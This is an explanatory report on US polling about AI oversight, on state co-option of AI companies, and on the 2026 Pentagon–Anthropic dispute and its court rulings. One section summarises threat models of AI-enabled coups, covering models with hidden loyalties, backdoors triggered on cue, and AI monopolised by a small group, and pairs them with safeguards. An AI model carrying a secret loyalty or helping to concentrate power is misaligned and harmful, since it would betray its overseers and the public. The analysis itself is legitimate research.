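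The government's role also changed, from a customer in March that wanted to use AI on the battlefield and possibly on its own citizens to a regulator in June. ARI found that 60% of Americans had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance tools without abusing them. Data for Progress found that 66% of likely voters, including 52% of Republicans, opposed letting the government compel access to AI for analysing citizens' personal data.

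Polls on these two disputes can't separate a preference for caution from a preference for government regulation, because both would lead people to give the same answers. A better test would be a case in which a regulator ordered a company to loosen its safeguards. People would then have to choose between caution, by siding with the company, and government regulation, by siding with the regulator.

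### Why people choose a government they distrust

Pew Research Center found in February 2026 that 74% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, yet 53% of Democrats in Verasight's survey would give it the final say. If both surveys describe the same people, at least 27% of Democrats hold both views.

The pattern goes back at least to July 2023, when YouGov polled 1,001 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution in deploying AI. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 82% of voters did not trust tech executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14% did not. Axios warned that support for regulation doesn't mean voters trust politicians and officials to get the rules right, citing an earlier KPMG study in which 49% of Americans were confident in the government's ability to regulate AI.

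The most obvious explanation is that people, like the imagined voter Ruth, have little confidence in officials and even less in companies. This fits the suspicion of companies' motives in Verasight's survey and the doubts about self-regulation in the CBS News and Reuters/Ipsos polls.

The federal government had a net score of −28 in Morning Consult's ratings, lower than the AI companies' −14, so the preference for government can't be explained simply by people thinking worse of companies in general. It must come from something about overseeing AI in particular.

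The most likely explanation is conflict of interest. An AI company that judges its own model has a financial interest in passing it. This would also explain why independent scientific bodies do so well when they are among the options, since they don't sell products or run for election.

Another explanation is that people want rules more than they want officials to have discretion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Even among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% said this. When the centre asked again between 16 June and 19 July, the figure was 68% (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The increase of 2.5 points is not statistically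 significant, and neither is the change in answers among the 1,241 people who took part in both surveys.

People who say the government has done too little are criticising it, so their answer is consistent with low confidence. Some rules also require little trust in regulators. In a survey by Anthropic, which has an interest in the subject, 47% of Americans picked holding AI companies legally liable for harm as one of the best ways to make sure AI benefits humanity. Liability works through lawsuits and courts, so no agency has to decide in advance which models are safe. But a wish for rules can't fully explain Verasight's result, because 49% gave officials the final say in a dispute, and a distrustful person would hesitate to give them that kind of discretion.

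A more sceptical explanation is that people agree with whatever a pollster proposes. It takes effort to think of an objection to a reasonable-sounding safeguard, and few people want to oppose "safety". This habit probably inflates some of the very high figures, including the 89% in Verasight's survey who supported independent review and the 86% in a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll who wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems.

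Pollsters can check for this by giving respondents two opposing options. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over no regulation by 78% to 14%. The institute has a position to promote, and "no regulation" is an easy option to reject. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) offered a fairer choice. In that survey, 59% thought AI should be strictly regulated because of its risks, and 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. The Annenberg question was also balanced, with "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount" as the options.

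Support for regulation falls from nearly 90% to around 60% or 65% when respondents have a serious alternative, but that is still a clear majority. People also reject proposals they dislike, as majorities did when Data for Progress asked whether they agreed that the government should be able to compel access to AI. A habit of agreeing also can't explain why 49% chose the government and 15% the companies, since respondents could have agreed with either option.

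Of the three explanations, the lesser evil best resolves the contradiction, provided that "evil" means being unfit to judge this particular matter. The wish for rules explains why demand for regulation is high even among people with no faith in regulators, and the habit of agreeing mainly affects how large the majorities look. None of these explanations makes the 49% evidence of confidence in the government.

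### An experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg, political scientists at the universities of Gothenburg and Stockholm, ran the best test of how much the choice of overseer matters compared with other features of a regulation. Their conjoint experiment in December 2025 had at least 2,000 respondents in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They registered their main hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick whichever result looked interesting afterwards.

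Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For example, one proposal might aim to strengthen people's safety, with technology firms developing national rules, while the other might aim to strengthen innovation, with government authorities developing international rules.

Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety were about 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. Having the government instead of firms develop the rules added only about three points, as did making the rules international. The purpose of the rules therefore mattered more than who wrote them, which fits the polls on Anthropic's two disputes, in which the public backed whichever side wanted more restraint.

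The preference for government also varied by country. It was significant in China, Germany, the UK and the US, and largest in China. Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms, and respondents in India and South Africa showed no significant preference. (The Indian result depends partly on the weighting, which counted a few respondents with little education up to 17 times over. Without weights, the preference for government was significant there too.)

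Indians had the highest trust in their own country to regulate AI in Pew's 25-country survey, but they showed no clear preference for government over firms. Americans had far less trust in their country but did prefer the government. This is hard to explain if people simply choose the institution they rate highly. Indians may also trust firms, which would make the choice matter less to them, while Americans may trust firms even less than the government to write rules.

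The type of AI use also made a difference. People preferred government authority in policing and warfare but had no clear preference in the workplace, where firms are the main users of AI. The question about warfare differed from those in the polls on the Pentagon dispute, which is why the results may seem to conflict. The experimenters asked who should develop the rules for military AI, while the pollsters asked whether a military that had already decided what it wanted could override a company's objections.

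The preference for government is less stable than the preference for safety. Compared with the first set of proposals respondents saw, the preference for government was 4.0 points stronger in the second and 2.9 points stronger in the third. Its average was about three points, so it must have been below one point in the first set. Respondents therefore barely favoured government at first. Perhaps they formed an opinion as they went along, or repeated comparisons drew their attention to a feature they would otherwise have ignored. The preference for safety did not vary significantly with the order of the sets.

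Only 61% of respondents passed an attention check, which required them to ignore a question about their news habits and tick "Radio" and "TikTok" instead. Respondents also chose the first proposal in a pair 56% of the time, a bigger advantage than government had over firms. Neither problem undermines the main results, because each feature appeared equally often in both positions and the preferences were slightly stronger among the 8,631 attentive respondents.

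Chinese respondents rated every proposal more highly than people elsewhere did, which the researchers attribute to differences in how people use rating scales. The experiment's forced choice also removes the effect of a habit of agreeing, because respondents cannot choose both proposals. This is a good reason to trust the three-point preference for government more than any comparison of average ratings.

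The experiment's main limit is that its proposals covered who would develop rules for AI in workplaces, police forces and armies, but not who should decide whether a frontier model is safe to release. A person might let technology firms draft the rules on AI at work, where the stakes are modest and the firms know the business, and still want the government to stop a dangerous model. The experiment also did not offer an independent body as an option, so it cannot show whether people would have preferred one to both the government and technology firms.

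### Whether trust leads people to support regulation

People's trust in institutions may also shape how much regulation they want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) studied this using the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey, which was nationally representative of the US. ("Digital minds" is the paper's term for generative AI systems such as chatbots.) The survey measured people's trust in the government, in AI companies and in AI itself, and how risky they thought AI was. The paper related these measures to support for soft policies, such as slowing AI development, and strong ones, such as banning some advanced systems.

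People with more trust in the government were more likely to support both kinds. Bullock and colleagues had expected this from research on environmental policy, where people who trust the government are more willing to accept taxes and bans that burden them. People with more trust in AI companies or in the technology were less likely to support restrictions, and those who saw greater risks were more likely to support them.

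The study can't establish that trust in government increases support for regulation, because it didn't randomly assign respondents their level of trust. People who already want regulation may trust the government more because it could regulate. A third factor, such as party, could also influence both. A Democrat was president in 2023, so Democrats would have been more inclined to trust the government, and many may also have supported regulation for unrelated reasons. Statistical adjustments can remove the influence of party and other characteristics that a survey measures, but not of those it doesn't measure.

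To test whether trust in the government affects support for AI regulation, researchers could show a random half of respondents a true account of an agency catching a dangerous product in time. If this raised both trust and support, it would be much better evidence of a causal link, although the account might also raise support by reminding people of danger.

Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, which is also only correlational, found no significant link between trust and support for regulation. This doesn't flatly contradict the results above. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which most people can accept whatever they think of the authorities. Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing down or banning AI, which would give a government a great deal of power over an industry, so support might depend more on trusting that government. The two surveys also covered different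 countries and years. On this evidence, people can want some regulation without trusting the government, but those who do trust it may be willing to let it go further.

### How a politician's name changes the answer

Verasight's survey included a small experiment. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed making AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. The other half read the same proposal attributed to "a Senator". Verasight reported 64% support among the 841 people who saw Sanders's name and 69% among the 849 who did not.

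The margin of error on a difference between two halves of this size is about 4.5 points, or around 5.3 after accounting for the sample's weighting. It is just possible that the drop for the public as a whole is due to chance.

The effect on Republicans was larger, with support falling from 59% to 48%. Even if only 350 to 400 Republicans saw each version, the margin of error on that 11-point drop would be eight or nine points, so the name very probably put some of them off. The name also seems to have hardened opinions generally, as the share who somewhat supported the proposal fell from 48% to 40%, while the shares who strongly supported and strongly opposed it each rose by three points.

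The finding that 69% of people would support handing half of an industry's shares to the public calls for caution because they were responding to a single sentence. Respondents heard no argument against the idea, no estimate of its cost and no mention of who would run the fund. They also had no "not sure" option. Early support for a new policy is often weakly held, and it can fall once people associate the policy with a politician they dislike.

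Democrats and Republicans gave nearly identical answers when Verasight asked about "the government" having the final say on AI safety. They might have split if it had asked about "the Trump administration", as they did when Change Research named Pete Hegseth.

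## The argument that states will turn AI companies to their own ends

More Americans would give the final say on AI safety to the government than to AI companies. But a government that can stop a company from releasing a model can also use that power for other purposes. The argument that states will turn AI companies to their own ends has four premises:

1. Advanced AI gives whoever controls it great military, economic and political power.
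2. People in office want that power.
3. The state has the legal and financial means to make companies comply.
4. The checks on those means, such as courts and legislatures, are weak or slow.

If all four premises are true, officeholders may turn oversight meant to protect the public into a way to control AI companies for their own benefit. Showing that this will happen, and not just that it could, would require strong evidence that the premises hold for most governments most of the time, and the available evidence is much weaker than that.

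### How much power AI gives, and who wants it

The claim about power is mostly about future systems. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how a small group could use AI to take over a country. It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, which the researchers acknowledge is far beyond the systems of 2025. Much less capable AI would be enough for lesser abuses. For example, a leader who wanted to watch his opponents could use a model that reads millions of messages and picks out the people organising a protest.

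The power also depends on other people not having it. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) describes the leading models as near-commodities, with free and Chinese competitors only a few months behind. If that remains true, a president who controlled one company would gain little advantage. Forethought's researchers expect it to change once AI can do AI research, because the leading developer might then improve so fast that a few months' lead would be an enormous advantage. Much of the disagreement about co-option is about which of these forecasts is right.

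A president can have ordinary reasons for wanting government AI systems to follow his orders promptly, so the argument's premise about what officeholders want does not require them to be would-be dictators. The danger is that a successor, or the same president in a crisis, will have systems that obey him too readily. Some elected leaders do go further. In Filan's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cites Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

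On the other hand, the US armed forces could have seized power at any time in living memory and have not done so. Officials also sometimes decline power. The executive order of June 2026, for example, ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. But the same administration relied on informal negotiation instead, which weakens the example because negotiation can leave officials with more discretion than a licensing law would. It seems safe to assume that most governments will want influence over AI companies and that a few leaders will want it for themselves.

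### How a state can control an AI company

Procurement is the mildest means, because a company that dislikes the conditions a government writes into a contract can give up the sale. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all Pentagon AI contracts include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Such a clause lets the government, rather than the company, decide what the model is used for, within the law. Refusing is harder for a company that gets more of its revenue from the government. *Creeping Control of Military Industry Unsettles Some Lawmakers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that President Trump has told defence contractors to stop buying back their own shares and to limit their chief executives' pay. An AI company with millions of private customers can refuse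 government demands more easily than these contractors can.

Governments can issue orders that companies are not free to refuse. The main American law for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under the act, the government can require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Officials use this power regularly, and few people dispute it. The president can also make a company accept a contract, and can allocate goods and services on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. The government used the allocation power to ration copper and aluminium during the Korean War but has barely used it since.

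Whether the act could force an AI company to drop its safety limits depends on what the government demands. If a company's contract bans the use of its model for mass surveillance and the government orders the model without the ban, officials could argue that they want the same product on different terms, which the allocation power seems to allow. The company could reply that its rules on use are part of the service, so the government is ordering something the company doesn't sell. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power slightly favours the government here. If the government instead ordered the company to retrain the model to remove its limits, the result would look much more like a new product, and the act does not clearly let the president demand one. Such an order might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts treat training decisions as expression.

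The Defense Production Act also lets the government demand information, and President Biden used that power in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have stretched a limited wartime law into a general tool for intervening in the economy.

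When officials blacklist a company, they declare it a security risk and stop agencies from buying its products. Other firms that sell to the government may also drop the company to protect their own contracts. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026. Blacklisting punishes a company without giving the state the use of its technology, so it is mainly useful as a warning to competitors. It is also hard to justify alongside a compulsory order. As Rozenshtein points out, officials can hardly call a supplier a national security risk and also claim that its product is so essential that they must compel the company to provide it.

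Under licensing, a company may not train, release or export a model until officials approve it. Export controls can similarly restrict who may use one. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk want licensing because it would let a regulator stop a dangerous model before it did any harm. But licensing is also easy to abuse quietly. Without rejecting anything, an official who can delay a release worth billions of dollars can let the company know that approval would come sooner if its chatbot gave more favourable answers about the president. Published criteria and fixed deadlines would make that harder, because the company could show that it had met the criteria and was still waiting.

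Ordinary shares make the state a part-owner, usually with votes and a share of any profits, while a "golden share" lets it veto certain decisions, however small its stake. The US government took a golden share in US Steel in 2025. By late 2026 it had stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The largest investment was $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat, as CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports. Shares like these give little formal control, but a chief executive is likely to listen to a shareholder who is also his regulator and customer. State shareholdings can also make oversight too lenient, since a government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it blocks one of the company's models.

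Secrecy rules control who may know what a company is doing. A government can classify research, so that publishing it becomes a crime, and can require staff to hold security clearances, which gives officials a say in who works there. There are good reasons for some of this. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that frontier AI research is vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage, and that spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer already. But secrecy differs from the other means a government can use because it also weakens the checks on them. Journalists cannot report on a programme they don't know about, and an employee who reveals an abuse may go to prison.

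### Whether the checks hold

Courts are the most obvious check, and they do rule against presidents. Rozenshtein mentions that the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, and that a magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Defying an order under the Defense Production Act can be a crime, so a company that received one would probably comply under protest and ask a judge to suspend it. Judges can sometimes do that within days.

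However, an official may get what he wants without giving an order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's appeals court, who observes that merely having a possible legal power can be enough to persuade a company to comply. A company weeks away from a major release may accept bad terms rather than go to court, even with a strong case. If it does, no judge considers whether the threat was lawful.

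Congress has been a weaker check on shareholdings. The government rescued the banks in 2008 under a law that Congress had passed for that purpose, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that the recent stakes went ahead without congressional approval. According to CFR's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, the administration did not need a new appropriation for its Intel stake because it used money left over from grants under the CHIPS Act, a Biden-era law to support chipmaking. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* contrasts the emergency rescues of 2008 with the new stakes, which are planned investments in industries the government considers strategic. The reason for owning shares in a rescued company ends with the emergency, but the government could consider an industry strategic indefinitely.

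The people who work at AI companies are a further check. The blog post *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* by jhallard argues that the obstacle to coercion is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by doing the work and never write down. A government could seize a company's computers and model files, but it couldn't make resentful researchers have good ideas, and many of them could resign. This protection will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research.

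Existing checks are better at stopping a government from openly seizing an AI company than from threatening it privately or making a deal that both sides have reason to keep quiet. A government that wants control therefore has good reason to avoid formal nationalisation.

### Gradual control or a single project

Some AI governance researchers expect states to turn AI companies to their own ends through what they call soft nationalisation. They think a complete takeover of the leading companies is unlikely. Some of these companies are part of very large corporations, such as Google, and separating them would be expensive and lead to years of litigation. Many American politicians also think competition is the reason the US leads in AI. The researchers expect a government worried about national security to start with reporting rules and contracts, then move on to vetting staff, approving large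 training runs and appointing directors as its worries grow. These measures would get it most of what it wants, so it would take full ownership only as a last resort.

The argument's main weakness is that it is too broad. Governments inspect slaughterhouses and license pilots, but people don't generally call that nationalisation. If every AI regulation counts as a step towards state control, the prediction is almost certain to come true. It is more useful if "state control" covers only cases where officials can direct what a company builds or whom it serves, rather than just set limits.

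Events up to the end of 2026 fit the prediction fairly well even in this narrower sense. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that the US has not pursued total nationalisation but is already moving along the softer path. Trump firmly rejected nationalising the leading AI developers when an interviewer asked, but said he might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. However, in June 2026 Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, warned other executives that supporters of nationalising AI developers had the momentum (Fortune, 2026).

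In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the US government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028. He expected that alarming demonstrations of what AI can do would convince officials that it would decide wars. The leading developers would then merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. A congressional commission on China has recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

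Aschenbrenner's prediction has more in common with soft nationalisation than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. He did not think the government would need to own the companies, and he compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The main difference is that he expected one project under one chain of command, while soft nationalisation leaves several companies competing under growing pressure. At the end of 2026 the leading developers were still rivals, though his deadline had not passed. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* accepts his premises about the pace and military importance of AI as plausible but denies that a government takeover follows from them.

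He also argued that a government project would be safer than leaving advanced AI to private companies. Once AI is powerful enough, he wrote, a company's chief executive could overthrow the government, and society doesn't keep nuclear weapons in check by letting many companies own them. He argued that constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He admitted he wasn't sure the government would be competent, and suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress as a whole did not know about the Manhattan Project.

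### AI-enabled coups

Forethought's researchers question the part of this argument that relies on generals. A leader who wants to stay in power illegally needs soldiers to enforce his orders and civil servants to carry them out, and he will fail if enough of them refuse. AI could remove the need for their cooperation in three ways.

Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military under pressure from a rival buys robot soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it. Davidson told Filan that programming such robots to follow the president's instructions might be completely legal under current American law.

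AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive might have AI researchers build a secret loyalty into the next model. That model would pass it on to its successors until one of them was running military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that conceal their aims until a trigger appears, but the deception so far is basic and easy to discover.

Finally, a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. They might use these systems to design weapons, break into military networks or outmanoeuvre political opponents with advice that no one else could match.

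A coup would not require control of the whole army. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side and to avoid killing one another. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing their victory. A coup could succeed if 10% of a robot army secretly obeyed one person and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

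The report names the heads of AI companies as likely culprits alongside heads of state and military officials, and considers company leaders the greatest risk for hidden loyalties. It therefore gives no support to the idea that keeping AI out of government hands would make it safe. Its proposed safeguards spread control among more people:

- AI developers should write rules against helping with coups into their models' specifications and their government contracts, let independent groups test whether models follow them, and audit models for hidden loyalties.
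- Their security should bind senior executives too, and several independent groups should have access to the most capable systems.
- Governments should require all this by law or contract, and should build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive.
- Government AI should not serve partisan interests. The military should buy its systems from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough of them to stage a coup.
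- Governments should avoid merging AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

The last recommendation contradicts Aschenbrenner's plan. He feared that competing companies would have their models stolen and would cut corners on safety, while Forethought's researchers fear what the person in charge of a single project could do. Both dangers are real if AI becomes as powerful as they expect, and neither side can measure which is larger.

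Much of Forethought's account relies on scenarios, because no one has staged an AI-enabled coup. A leader strong enough to attempt one might also be strong enough to remove the safeguards first. The researchers concede this but argue that one leader could not remove some protections, such as limits built into a supplier's system. Hadshar later told Qureshi, a podcast host, that power could become extremely concentrated without any coup. Courts, elections and the press evolved to work at human speed, and they might continue to exist while people with vast AI workforces acted faster than these institutions could respond.

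### Public ownership and its critics

Schneier and Sanders argue that private companies are not a safe alternative to the state. OpenAI and Anthropic both began by promising to develop AI for humanity's benefit, but Schneier and Sanders think market pressure has drawn both away from that aim. If investors ever decide that the companies can't make enough money, they say, the US should turn the companies into public bodies. Research would continue in something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The computing centres would operate like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on what they charge. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories. A public developer would have no advertisers to please and could publish how its models work.

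This plan addresses co-option more than its title suggests. It separates research from computing and divides computing among many owners, which would make it harder for one official to control everything. The weak point is Congress, which let the administration acquire dozens of shareholdings without its approval. A public laboratory would need legal protection from the sitting president, such as directors with fixed terms and a budget the president couldn't withhold. Schneier and Sanders also worry less than Forethought about what a captured laboratory could do, because they consider artificial general intelligence fanciful.

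Adam Thierer argues against government control of AI in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. He objects to "soft" arrangements such as shareholdings and profit-sharing as much as to outright ownership, because both replace competition with political decisions. Nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, he argues, and competition among many firms shows which do. Once the government owns part of the industry, officials have to decide which firms to support and which technical approaches to pursue. Thierer thinks the history of state control over communications technology shows that such control endangers both free speech and innovation. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes and rules that apply generally.

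General rules protect well against co-option, because an official cannot easily use a rule that binds every developer to reward a friend or punish a critic. Thierer's argument is much stronger against ownership than against safety regulation, although someone still has to decide whether a particular model breaks a general rule, and that person will have some discretion. His argument also depends on continued competition. Forethought's researchers expect the rising cost of training to leave fewer and fewer companies able to compete, and if one company were far ahead, leaving AI to the market would put that company in control of it.

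### When companies capture the state

Many critics of the AI industry worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over the officials meant to regulate it that they serve its interests. This can happen without bribery. A rule on AI testing matters a lot to a few companies but only slightly to each member of the public, so the companies send more lobbyists. Regulators also depend on the companies for technical information and may hope to work for them. The resulting rules can be too weak, or so expensive to follow that only the largest companies can comply.

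AI adds some new routes to capture. Hadshar imagines a future in which political parties use AI systems to help choose their candidates, and the companies that run the systems bias them towards candidates who approve of the companies. Voters would still choose, but from a list that the industry had already filtered. This is speculation, whereas lobbying and industry money in elections are already familiar.

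The same deal can involve both capture and co-option. Fortune described a public stake in AI companies that lose tens of billions of dollars a year as a bailout in disguise. A government that bought such a stake would gain influence over the companies and a financial reason to protect them. The public could be harmed both by weak safety rules and by an AI industry that owed favours to the president. Such deals are possible because officials can exercise discretion in private, so open procedures guard against both capture and co-option.

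### A test for co-option

An elected government is entitled to direct companies, sometimes against their wishes, and could not oversee them if every such order counted as co-option. But accepting every appeal to national security would hide real cases of co-option. Four questions help to distinguish co-option from legitimate oversight.

| Question | Suggests legitimate direction | Suggests co-option |
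| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gains? | The public would still benefit if another party took office | The benefit goes to current leaders, their party or their allies |
| What is the authority? | The legislature approved this kind of action for this purpose | Officials stretch an unrelated law or rely on threats |
| Who is covered? | Every company in the same position | One company, singled out after it criticised or refused officials |
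| Who can object? | The reasons are public, and a court or legislature can reverse the action in time | The terms are secret, or take effect before anyone can review them |

The most important question is who gains, because co-option means making companies serve the people in office. The other questions help in judging officials' motives, since officials rarely admit to selfish ones.

Rationing copper during the Korean War was clearly legitimate because Congress had authorised it, the war had created a real shortage, and the controls covered a whole market. The Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the steel mills in 1952. But the seizure was not co-option, because he was trying to prevent a strike from cutting off steel during a war, with little obvious benefit to himself. Conversely, a regulator who lawfully delays a licence because a company's chatbot mocks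 the president is co-opting the company without breaking any rule that a court could easily enforce.

The Intel stake is a doubtful use of power but not clearly co-option. Trump announced it days after calling for the company's chief executive to resign, which looks like pressure on a single firm, and the money came from a fund that Congress had created for grants. But the main terms were public, and the shares belong to the government, so a future president of either party will inherit them. It would clearly become co-option if officials used their influence to make Intel hire their allies or favour their donors.

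The test also has to cover the measures together, because control can build up gradually. A contract, a secrecy rule and a shareholding might each have a good public reason but together let one official decide what a company's AI will do. Forethought's limit on how much military AI any one person may direct addresses this problem, since it applies however that person gained control.

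## Cases of state pressure on AI companies

In February 2026 the US government threatened to force Anthropic to supply its models without restrictions, then blacklisted the company as a danger to national security. The case is unusually well documented because both sides had to give evidence in court. It involved several of the powers a state can use to control an AI company, and it tested whether courts could limit their use.

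### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The version made for them came with a contractual ban on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban and could not see how officials used the model. The Pentagon did not at first treat the ban as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

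That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables uses that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency that lawfully buys location data from a broker could use a model to turn millions of records into a history of each person's movements.

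The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic had told officials in December 2025 that they would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to a ban. A commander mid-operation would have good reason to dislike that. But the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, as WFMD reported.

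If Parnell was right, the two sides disagreed less about what the military would do than about who would decide what was allowed. The Pentagon wanted to settle each case by its own reading of the law, while Anthropic wanted a written ban that would also bind later officials with different plans.

### The threats and the blacklisting

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said nothing about the model being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the bans.

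The government never invoked the act, so no court has ruled on whether the government could use it to force an AI company to drop its limits. Lin later pointed out that the threat to invoke the act contradicted the claim that Anthropic was a danger to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that Anthropic understood that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that the company could not in good conscience provide the access requested. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

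On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. He called the company "radical left" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to its military contracts.

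Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, in letters the company received on 4 March. One is a military procurement statute covering sensitive information systems, which defines the risk as an adversary sabotaging or subverting such a system. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which could lead to a wider ban across civilian agencies after a review. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the government had never publicly applied such a label to an American company before.

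Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, written one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that the company had engaged "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and told him they were "very close". The simplest explanation is that officials used the designation as leverage to get the contract they wanted, although they may also have thought that a deal would remove the risk.

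The announcements hurt Anthropic before any judge had considered them. According to the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, also by Lin, more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries, and deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled. The government's lawyer told Lin in March that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When she asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he didn't know. An official can therefore hurt a company with a statement he has no legal power to enforce, because its customers risk more by testing the statement than by obeying it.

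### What the courts decided

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. By late November 2026 it had won one and lost the other.

| Date (2026) | Court | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 March | Federal district court, San Francisco | Temporarily blocks Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the military procurement statute |
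| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to pause the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act |
| 27 August | Federal district court, San Francisco | Rules that the measures before it were unlawful and grants a permanent injunction |
| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the designation under the Supply Chain Security Act, 2–1 |

Lin held in August that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that the company did not meet the military procurement statute's definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on military systems. It argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged update, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model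 whose workings are opaque. Lin wrote that this left only "trust" as a reason to single out Anthropic, and that officials distrusted the company because it had criticised them.

The judge's ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. She also rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers by ordering agencies to stop using its products. The ruling therefore limits how the government may punish a supplier but does not entitle a supplier to a contract on its own terms.

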